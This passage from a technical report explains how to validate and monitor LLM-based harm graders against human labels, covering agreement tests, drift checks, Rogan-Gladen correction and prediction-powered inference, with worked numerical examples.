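3. Count the share of outputs on which the model does at least as well as the excluded person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
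4. Use a t-test to decide whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Repeat this for every person, and adjust the results for the number of tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose Ana, Ben and the model label an output harmful, and Carl labels it harmless. With Carl left out, the model matches both remaining people and Carl matches neither, so the model wins. With Ana left out, she and the model match Ben but not Carl, so they tie.

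Ties cause a serious problem when harm is rare. Suppose three crowd workers label 100 outputs, agree on all of them, and find four harmful. A program that never flags anything ties with each person on the 96 harmless outputs and loses on the four harmful ones, so its share is 96% and each person's is 100%. That four-point gap is significantly smaller than the ten-point allowance (p is about 0.002 for each person). The program therefore counts as beating all three people and passes the test, even though it missed every harmful output.

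Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for skewed labels. Testers can also run the test on a sample with similar numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, on which a program that never flags anything would fail badly. They would then need to estimate the false-alarm rate in ordinary use separately.

The same people also have to label many of the same outputs, which rarely happens in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each output, replaces one with the model's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the increase in disagreement is reliably no more than 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4, so alpha may fall by up to 0.04.

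Because alpha corrects for chance, this version detects the program that never flags anything. In the example with four harmful outputs, replacing one person with the program would reduce alpha from 1 to about 0.49.

In the new test's default setting, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). None passed on a hate-speech dataset or on one about persuasion. On the 350 provocative chatbot conversations from DICES, human alpha was only 0.20, and replacing one person's label with a model's reduced it further for 10 of the 11 models. The 11 included current models from Google and OpenAI, so testers can't assume that a recent model can adequately replace a safety rater.

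Omar and colleagues found that about 100 outputs are often enough, but that tasks with only two labels need more. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement.

A grader needs a separate test for each harm, because doing well on one, such as violence, is little evidence that it will do well on another, such as flattery. In the earlier study, every model passed when judging the colours in images of skin lesions, but the models struggled with the lesions' shapes.

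Passing either test shows only that the grader could replace a typical annotator, who may miss a quarter of the harm, so the grader's harm rate may still be wrong. Teams that can't tolerate missing that much should set a direct requirement, such as catching at least 90% of harmful outputs, and should require the low end of the estimated range to meet it. The grader in the worked example has an estimated sensitivity of 77%, with a range from 54% to 94%, so the check gives them no basis for accepting it.

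### Repeating the check

If the grader's agreement with people falls from one month to the next, the grader may have changed, or the outputs may have become harder to grade. Testers need two sets of outputs to tell these causes apart.

*Who Drifted* (2026) describes the first, which it calls an anchor set. Testers choose a collection of outputs before monitoring begins, have people label it, and never change the outputs or the labels. They re-score it with the grader after every change to the model, prompt or threshold. If the scores change, the grader must be the cause. The set has to include many harmful outputs, or it won't reveal a loss of sensitivity. Developers also have to keep it out of the examples they use to improve the grader.

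The second is a fresh sample of current outputs, drawn the same way as the original spot-check. If the grader scores the frozen set as before but disagrees with people more often on the fresh sample, the outputs have probably changed. For example, a new version of a chatbot might refuse less bluntly, or users might have started asking about a new subject.

The way the human checkers label outputs may also have changed. Testers can find out by mixing some old outputs into the fresh sample, without identifying them, and comparing the new labels with the original ones.

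### A limit for false alarms

Random variation will make the results differ a little every time, so testers need a rule for when to investigate. Suppose the grader's normal false-alarm rate is 3%, and each round includes 200 randomly chosen harmless outputs. The standard deviation of the measured rate is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 200) ≈ 1.2%.

A common rule in industrial quality control is to investigate results more than three standard deviations above normal. Here that means a false-alarm rate above about 6.6%, or at least 14 false alarms in 200. An unchanged grader would exceed this limit about once in 300 rounds.

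Under a looser rule, such as investigating every result that had a 5% chance of occurring by accident, testers who checked weekly would have a 93% chance of at least one needless investigation in a year. *Who Drifted* uses a statistical method that keeps the overall chance of a false alert low however often testers check the results.

The three-deviation rule is slow to detect moderate changes, though. If the false-alarm rate doubled to 6%, a round of 200 harmless outputs would exceed the limit only about a third of the time. With 800 per round, the limit would fall to about 4.8%, and a round at the doubled rate would exceed it more than 90% of the time.

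This limit applies to fresh outputs. The frozen set contains the same outputs every time, so an unchanged grader should give nearly the same verdicts. Testers can compare those verdicts one by one and look into much smaller changes. The limit also holds only if the harmless outputs were chosen at random. A spot-check that deliberately includes many flagged outputs will contain too many false alarms, so testers have to weight the results before comparing them with the limit.

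### People change their criteria as they grade

A frozen set works only if its labels remain correct, but people often revise their idea of a good or bad output while grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift. They watched nine professionals who work with language models use a tool for building automated graders. The tool suggests grading criteria, has the user mark outputs as good or bad, and picks the automated checks that best match those marks. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades.

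Letting people grade a few outputs first did not solve the problem, because they kept refining the criteria as they saw more. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen. The study was small, was not about harm, and didn't measure how much the revisions would change a reported rate. But the same thing could easily happen with a harm rubric. A checker might accept several replies that describe a dangerous method in general terms, then see a more detailed one and decide that the earlier ones were harmful too.

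Testers can reduce the problem by running a pilot round, revising the rubric, and discarding the pilot labels before the real check begins. If the rubric changes later, people have to relabel the affected outputs, including those in the frozen set. Otherwise, the grader will apply the new definition while the reference labels reflect the old one, and a better rubric will make the grader look less accurate.

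Good agreement scores don't remove the need to read outputs, either. In the recommendation system that relabels a sample every week, the grader stayed within the human range on every measure throughout a large online test, but the weekly readings kept revealing failure patterns that didn't show in the scores, including gaps in the rubric.

### When to check again

Regular checks catch gradual changes, but some events call for one immediately.

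| Event | What testers should do |
|---|---|
| The grader's model, prompt or threshold changes | Re-score the frozen set before using any new results |
| The rubric changes | Relabel the frozen set, then re-score it |
| Developers update the system under test or its safeguards | Draw a fresh sample of flagged and unflagged outputs |
| The system reaches a new language or group of users, or testers try a new kind of attack | Grade the new outputs by hand until there are enough labels to test the grader on them |
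| The share of flagged outputs jumps | Draw a fresh sample, and re-score the frozen set |
| A complaint or incident reveals a serious miss | Search for similar outputs, and check the grader on them |
| The human checkers change or begin to disagree more | Have them relabel some old outputs |
| A harm appears that the rubric doesn't cover | Return to manual grading until people agree on a definition |
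| The grader no longer meets the required sensitivity | Return to manual grading for any decision that depends on it |

The share of flagged outputs is the easiest of these to monitor because it needs no human labels. In the example, the grader flagged 600 of 10,000 outputs. If only chance were at work, the flagged share in later batches of that size would nearly always stay between 5.3% and 6.7%. But the share can also stay steady while the grader gets worse, because an increase in misses can cancel out an increase in false alarms.

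A grader can change without its users noticing, because a company that provides a model over the internet may alter how it runs the model without changing the model's name. Re-scoring the frozen set on a schedule, as well as after known changes, is an easy way to catch this.

### What official guidance asks for

Two government-backed documents from 2026 cover automated evaluation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first, an initial public draft of voluntary guidelines called NIST AI 800-2, in January. The guidelines cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on the draft by 31 March. A final version does not seem to have appeared by July, when the second document still cited the draft.

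The second comes from nine countries and the European Union, which work together as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. (Its earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.) The network's *Best Practice* tells evaluators to decide separately whether to automate grading, because automation can push them towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score. It says that evaluators who use an LLM judge should compare its verdicts with human judgments on a representative sample. It also recommends periodic human review, keeping the judge's logs, and using the same rubric and grader for every system in a comparison.

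This is consistent with the procedure described here, but the network doesn't say how large the sample should be, how closely the judge should match people, or how often to repeat the comparison. "Representative" also needs interpretation when harm is rare. A simple random sample of 450 outputs from the worked example would contain about 18 harmful ones, and the grader would have missed only about four of those. Sampling the flagged and unflagged outputs separately and weighting the results represents the same collection and gives a more precise estimate of the harm rate.

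Both documents focus on what models can do, but harm measurement is mostly about what they actually do. The network explicitly leaves out red teaming, AI agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticises NIST's draft for a similar emphasis. The comment recommends that evaluators run each task several times and report how severe the failures are, because an average gives a badly formatted answer and a deleted database equal weight.

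Their comment also gives a reason to check the reference answers along with the grader. Some answer keys in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, were wrong, so agents that had solved those tasks and were confident about it looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, nearly every agent's score for predicting its own success improved. A spot-check can similarly make a grader look less accurate than it is if people count every disagreement with the human label as the grader's mistake.

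## How to correct an automated harm rate with human labels

The share of outputs that a grader flags includes false alarms and leaves out misses, so it rarely equals the harm rate. If people have checked random samples of both the flagged and unflagged outputs, testers can estimate the harm rate by weighting each sample's result by that group's share of all outputs. This method gave the 4.1% estimate in the last section. Often, though, testers have only a calibration set from an earlier test or one small random sample of labeled outputs. They can still estimate the harm rate with the Rogan-Gladen correction or prediction-powered inference, but these methods need different kinds of labels and fail in different ways.

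### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the earlier formula for the flagged share:

flagged share = sensitivity × harm rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harm rate).

Solving for the harm rate gives

harm rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

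The numerator subtracts the rate at which the grader would flag outputs if all of them were harmless. The denominator, called Youden's J, is the grader's flag rate on harmful outputs minus its flag rate on harmless ones.

Suppose a grader flags 6% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 3.9%. We can check this with 10,000 outputs, of which 390 are harmful. The grader flags 80% of those (312) and 3% of the other 9,610 (about 288), for a total of 600, or 6%.

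If the specificity were 94% instead of 97%, false alarms would account for all 600 flags, and the corrected harm rate would be zero instead of 3.9%.

This grader's raw rate overstates the true harm rate when fewer than about 13% of outputs are harmful and understates it when more are. At a true rate of 30%, for example, the grader would flag only 26% of outputs.

### Why specificity dominates the uncertainty

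The correction is only as good as the measured sensitivity and specificity, which usually come from a few hundred labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − H)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + H² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where F is the flagged share of n outputs, H is the corrected harm rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity measured on m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless calibration outputs.

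Suppose the grader scored 10,000 outputs and, in the calibration set, caught 40 of 50 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 6 of 200 harmless ones. The standard error of the corrected harm rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so the simple 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 7.0%. About 93% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity estimate.

Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because an error in the false-alarm rate affects the 96% of outputs that are harmless, while an error in sensitivity affects only the 4% that are harmful. If the grader had wrongly flagged three calibration outputs instead of six, the corrected rate would be 5.7%, and with nine it would be 2.0%. If it had caught 35 or 45 of the harmful outputs instead of 40, the corrected rate would change only to 4.5% or 3.4%.

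The table shows how the interval changes when testers collect ten times as much of one kind of data and the measured rates stay the same.

| Data | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10,000 outputs, 50 harmful and 200 harmless labels | 0.8%–7.0% |
| 100,000 outputs | 0.9%–6.9% |
| 500 harmful labels | 0.9%–6.9% |
| 2,000 harmless labels | 2.7%–5.1% |

The simple interval is unreliable when it depends on so few errors. Lee and colleagues recommend adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each calibration group before calculating the interval. Here the adjusted interval runs from about 0.02% to 6.7%, so it barely excludes a harm rate of zero.

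Lee and colleagues tested the adjusted interval in simulations of a judge that rejected 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. With 1,000 answers and 200 calibration labels, the 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval calculated from the judge's raw score almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors canceled out.

The correction converts the automated grader's harm rate into the rate that human labelers would report, so it doesn't correct the labelers' own mistakes, however many labels they provide.

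### Splitting the labels between harmful and harmless outputs

Testers who can choose the mix of their calibration set should include more outputs of the kind that contributes more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for a grader that is fairly accurate:

harmless labels / harmful labels ≈ (1/F − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)].

For the grader in the example, the ratio is about 6, so the 250 labels would go to 35 harmful and 215 harmless outputs. The interval would extend about 3.0 points on either side of the estimate, compared with 3.8 points for an equal split.

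The rule uses the error rates that the testers are trying to measure, so they first label a pilot set with, for example, ten outputs of each kind. Even a rough pilot is useful. If the grader caught 8 of 10 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged none of the 10 harmless ones, the method would add one success and one failure to each count and then split the labels into 25 harmful and 225 harmless. That split also gives an interval of about 3.0 points on either side.

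Harmful examples are hard to collect because nobody knows which outputs are harmful until people have labelled them. At a harm rate of 3.9%, people would have to label about 1,280 random outputs to find 50 harmful ones, and the other 1,230 or so would be harmless. If testers took harmful examples only from the outputs the grader flagged, the measured sensitivity would be 100%, because the grader has already caught all of them. Examples from red teaming avoid this problem, but they may be easier or harder to recognise than the harm in ordinary outputs.

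The correction also works for severity scales. Testers estimate how often the grader assigns each level to outputs that people put at each level, instead of estimating only two error rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided the extremes of a six-level scale. Of 1,000 items, 50 belonged at the top level. The judge put about 43 there, and the corrected estimate was 57, which was no closer to the truth. The correction did improve the estimates for most other levels. More levels mean more error rates to estimate, so testers with few labels may have to merge rare levels.

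### Prediction-powered inference

If people have labelled a random sample of the system's own outputs, testers already have an unbiased estimate of the harm rate, which is the share of the sample that people called harmful. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses the grader to make that estimate more precise:

harm rate = human rate on the sample + weight × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate on the sample).

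Suppose people label a random 300 of the 10,000 outputs and judge 13 (4.3%) harmful. The grader flagged 6% of all 10,000 outputs but 21 (7%) of these 300. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 4.3% + (6% − 7%) = 3.3%. The correction lowers the estimate because the sample has a higher share of flagged outputs than the full collection, so it probably has a higher share of harmful ones too.

If people label a random sample, a biased grader does not bias the result, because the bias affects both of the grader's rates and cancels on average when one is subtracted from the other. A grader that flagged every output would add 100% and subtract 100%, leaving the human rate unchanged. A grader that wrongly flagged every crime story would, on average, do so equally often in the sample and in the collection. If people labelled mostly difficult conversations instead, the two rates would differ for reasons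 other than chance, and the estimate would be biased.

### Choosing the weight

A weight of 0 leaves the grader out of the estimate, and a weight of 1 counts a difference in the flagged share in full. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. For yes/no labels, in the form given here, that weight is the harmful share of the flagged outputs minus the harmful share of the unflagged outputs.

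Suppose 11 of the 21 flagged outputs in the sample are harmful (52.4%), as are 2 of the 279 unflagged ones (0.7%). The best weight is about 0.52, and the estimate is 4.3% − 0.52 × 1% = 3.8%. Each extra flagged output in the sample adds about half a harmful output on average, so the correction subtracts about half of the extra flags.

Weighting the two groups as in the spot-check gives the same result. The flagged group contributes 6% × 52.4% and the unflagged group 94% × 0.7%, for a total of 3.8%. For yes/no labels, prediction-powered inference with the best weight is therefore another way of doing that calculation, but it is more useful when the grader returns a score. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, note that the human and automated scores don't have to be on the same scale. The automated score could fall as the human score rises, because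 the weight would then be negative.

The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only when the weight doesn't depend on the labels in the sample. Choosing the weight from the same 300 labels, as above, adds a small error that shrinks as the sample grows. Testers can avoid this error by taking the weight from an earlier sample.

### Comparing the methods on the same labels

The table shows the result of applying each method to these 300 labels. The last column is the standard error each method would have over many such samples if the true harm rate were 3.9% and the grader had 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

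| Method | Estimate from this sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels alone | 4.3% | 1.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 3.3% | 1.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.1% | 1.4 points |

A weight of 1 adds almost no precision here because the grader makes errors on 3.7% of outputs, almost as many as are harmful. The Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone, because it uses the labels only to measure the grader's errors. It ignores how many outputs in the random sample people labeled harmful, which is the most direct evidence of the harm rate.

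Chen and colleagues prove that, with large random samples, prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1 has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect. The best weight reduces the variance further, and in their simulations it made intervals 35–55% narrower than a weight of 1 did. When the grader was right only 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those with the best weight.

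Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and the human votes on 10% of the comparisons (about 40 to 50 votes) served as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27–30 points wide with the best weight, 35–44 with a weight of 1, and 76–96 with Rogan-Gladen. The human votes alone would have given narrower intervals, about 25 points wide by the standard formula. The judges were too weak to add useful information, so the best correction gave their verdicts little weight.

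Lee and colleagues calculate when Rogan-Gladen gives a better estimate than human labels alone, assuming a random calibration sample and an unlimited number of automated verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, it does so only when the harm rate is between about 6% and 94%. For a harm rate of 1%, both have to be about 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

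### Reusing labels across systems

Rogan-Gladen's main advantage is that testers can reuse the labels. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every system, one calibration set is enough for all of them. Prediction-powered inference needs a new labeled random sample from each system, so comparing ten systems with 300 labels each takes 3,000 labels.

Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that if testers use labels from one system to estimate the rate for another, prediction-powered inference is unbiased only with a weight of 1/J, which reduces it to the Rogan-Gladen formula. This weight is 1.3 for the grader in the example, but a grader with a J of 0.1 has a weight of 10, which also multiplies any difference in how the grader treats the two systems by ten.

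Fiedler tested this on exam questions with known answers, comparing how often Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B were right. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the difference each method estimated, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
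| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Sharing the labels more than doubled the raw error. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overestimated the gap, and its interval did not contain the true value. The method is unbiased, meaning its estimates are correct on average over many random samples, but the estimate from any one sample can still be far off.

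Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference. Testers shouldn't share labels between systems if a confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, but an interval that includes zero doesn't make sharing safe. In mathematics, the interval included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the confidence interval for that gap excluded zero.

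For rare harms, comparing J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) across systems can miss important differences in the grader's error rates. Suppose the grader has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity on system A, and 82% and 95% on system B. J is 0.77 for both. If both systems have a true harm rate of 3.9%, the grader will flag 6% of A's outputs and 8% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 3.9% for A and 6.5% for B. Testers should therefore compare the false-alarm rates directly, which here are 3% for A and 5% for B.

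That comparison takes many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 3% and 6%, testers need about 750 harmless outputs from each system. If they must first show that sharing labels is justified, they lose much of the saving from sharing, although they can reuse that evidence in later tests of the same systems.

### When the outputs differ from the calibration set

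Lee and colleagues say their estimator remains unbiased under distribution shift, meaning that the calibration outputs differ from the ones under test. They prove this for one kind of shift, in which the harm rate changes while the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

This is useful when the calibration set contains extra harmful outputs. Suppose half of it is harmful, compared with 3.9% of the outputs under test. The grader would still catch 80% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flag 3% of the harmless ones, so the Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 3.9%. Prediction-powered inference would start from a human rate of 50% and a flagged share of 41.5%. With a weight of 1, it would estimate 50% + (6% − 41.5%) = 14.5%. (Testers who know how they selected the extra harmful outputs could weight the sample to fix this.)

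Sensitivity and specificity often change along with the harm rate. HarmBench's classifier missed three times as many harmful replies when they were rewritten as stories, and attacks produce kinds of replies that a calibration set may not contain. If an attack halved the example grader's sensitivity to 40% while the true harm rate stayed at 3.9%, the grader would flag 4.4% of outputs. Correcting that with the old error rates would give 1.9%, which is much further from the true rate. If the attack instead doubled the false alarm rate to 6%, the grader would flag 8.9%, and the correction would only lower that to 7.6%, still almost twice the true rate. The interval doesn't account for the change in either case, because it assumes that the old error rates still apply.

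Lee and colleagues' evidence does not cover such cases. Their simulation of shift kept the judge's error rates fixed, and their tests on real data split the same collection at random, so the calibration and test outputs were alike. They acknowledge that the error rates could change with an answer's length or style, or with the type of prompt. They suggest measuring the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group, and combining the results. This works for differences that testers anticipated and have enough labels to measure. For a new model or a new attack, people need to label some of the new outputs. If they label a random sample, they can use prediction-powered inference without assuming that the old error rates still hold.

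### Corrected rates below zero

The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a negative harm rate when the flagged share is smaller than the measured false-alarm rate. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026), which measured how often language models recommend products, businesses or films that aren't in a catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each recommendation was in the catalogue, and a person checked 201 of its verdicts.

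On the film catalogue, the judge put the share of missing titles at 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7% for the four models tested. After correction, three of the four rates were below zero. The published figures imply that the judge's one error on this catalogue was rejecting one of the 40 labelled films that were present. The measured false-alarm rate is therefore 2.5%, which is higher than three of the four raw rates, so correcting for it pushes those three below zero. Ravikumar instead attributes the negative rates to having only three labelled titles that were missing. One error in 40 is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%, so we can't tell from the labels whether the judge found any missing films.

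Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result and reported that the correction was unusable for films. The correction worked better on a catalogue of toys, where missing titles were common, and widened the range of rates across the four models from 49–61% to 44–65%.

Testers can expect negative corrected rates when the harm is rare and there are few harmless labels. If the example grader had only 50 harmless labels, the corrected rate would be zero or below about one time in five, even though the true rate is 3.9%. It is reasonable to round a negative rate up to zero, since a harm rate can't be negative, but not to report "no harm found". The upper end of the interval is more informative because it shows how high the true rate could plausibly be.

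### Comparisons that stay undecided

Correcting a difference between two conditions is even harder, because the rate in each condition has its own uncertainty. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) studied whether pressure makes language models invent facts. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. In a follow-up message, Crayton either asked them neutrally to reconsider or insisted that the subject existed and demanded a direct answer. An automated scorer counted replies that made unsupported claims.

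The scorer looked accurate overall, with an F1 score of 0.92, but it wrongly flagged 1 of 25 harmless replies after the neutral message and 5 of 28 after the insistent one. Across 300 matched pairs of replies, it flagged unsupported claims 11.3 points more often under pressure. Crayton corrected the result for each condition using the scorer's error rates in that condition, which reduced the difference to 3.2 points. The 95% interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7, so the corrected result can't show whether pressure increased the claims, reduced them or had no effect.

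Labelling the 300 pairs directly gave a much clearer result, 7.0 points with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. This took 600 labels instead of the 96 used for the correction, but it did not require assuming that error rates from one sample apply to another. The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so the study shows how uncertain a correction can be but doesn't establish what labels people would have given.

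Gao and colleagues use prediction-powered inference to compare two systems. People score both systems' outputs on some of the inputs, and the automated grader scores both systems on all of them. The method then uses the difference between the two systems' scores on each input. On six machine-translation datasets, scoring both systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using different inputs for each. Using the same inputs helps most when some are hard for both systems, because the variation in difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

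### How many labels a grader can save

If the human-labelled sample is random and there are many more automated verdicts than labels, a grader reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between its scores and people's. Gao and colleagues show this for comparisons, using the correlation between score differences. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the number by 36%, so 640 labels with the grader would be as informative as 1,000 without it.

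For yes/no labels, the share of human labels saved is at most sensitivity × precision, as long as the grader flags harmful outputs at a higher rate than harmless ones. The share is close to that product when harm is rare and specificity is high. The grader with 80% sensitivity has a precision of 52% and saves about 39% of the labels. The grader from the start of this report, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, has a precision of only 8% when one output in 1,000 is harmful, so it saves about 7%.

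A grader whose flags are wrong at least half the time therefore can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a similar limit for judges of right and wrong answers. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The equivalent condition in harm measurement is that the grader makes at least as many errors as there are harmful outputs. This happens exactly when its precision is 50% or less, as is the case for most graders when the harm is rare.

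The limit assumes that people label a random sample of outputs. The savings can be much larger if they use the grader's flags to decide which outputs to read. When one output in 1,000 is harmful, a grader that saves 7% of the labels under random sampling would save about 83% with the best split of checks between flagged and unflagged outputs.

### What to report

Readers can't judge a corrected rate without knowing what went into it. A report should state:

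- the raw rate, with the number of outputs the grader scored and the number it flagged
- the corrected rate and the method, including the weight if testers used prediction-powered inference
- a confidence interval that accounts for the calibration labels as well as the number of outputs
- how many harmful and harmless outputs people labelled, and how many of each the grader got wrong
- how the testers chose those outputs, which system produced them, and whether they used the same labels to correct more than one system.

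Fiedler adds that testers should report J for each system in a comparison and make weaker claims when it is low. They shouldn't try several corrections and publish the most favourable one.

For the example grader, the result could be reported as: "The grader flagged 600 of 10,000 outputs (6.0%). In calibration, it caught 40 of 50 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 6 of 200 harmless ones. The Rogan-Gladen corrected harm rate is 3.9% (simple 95% interval 0.8% to 7.0%). The harmful calibration outputs came from red teaming of the same system, and the harmless ones from a random sample of its ordinary outputs." These details show that the corrected rate depends heavily on six false alarms, and that the grader's sensitivity may not apply to harm in ordinary use.
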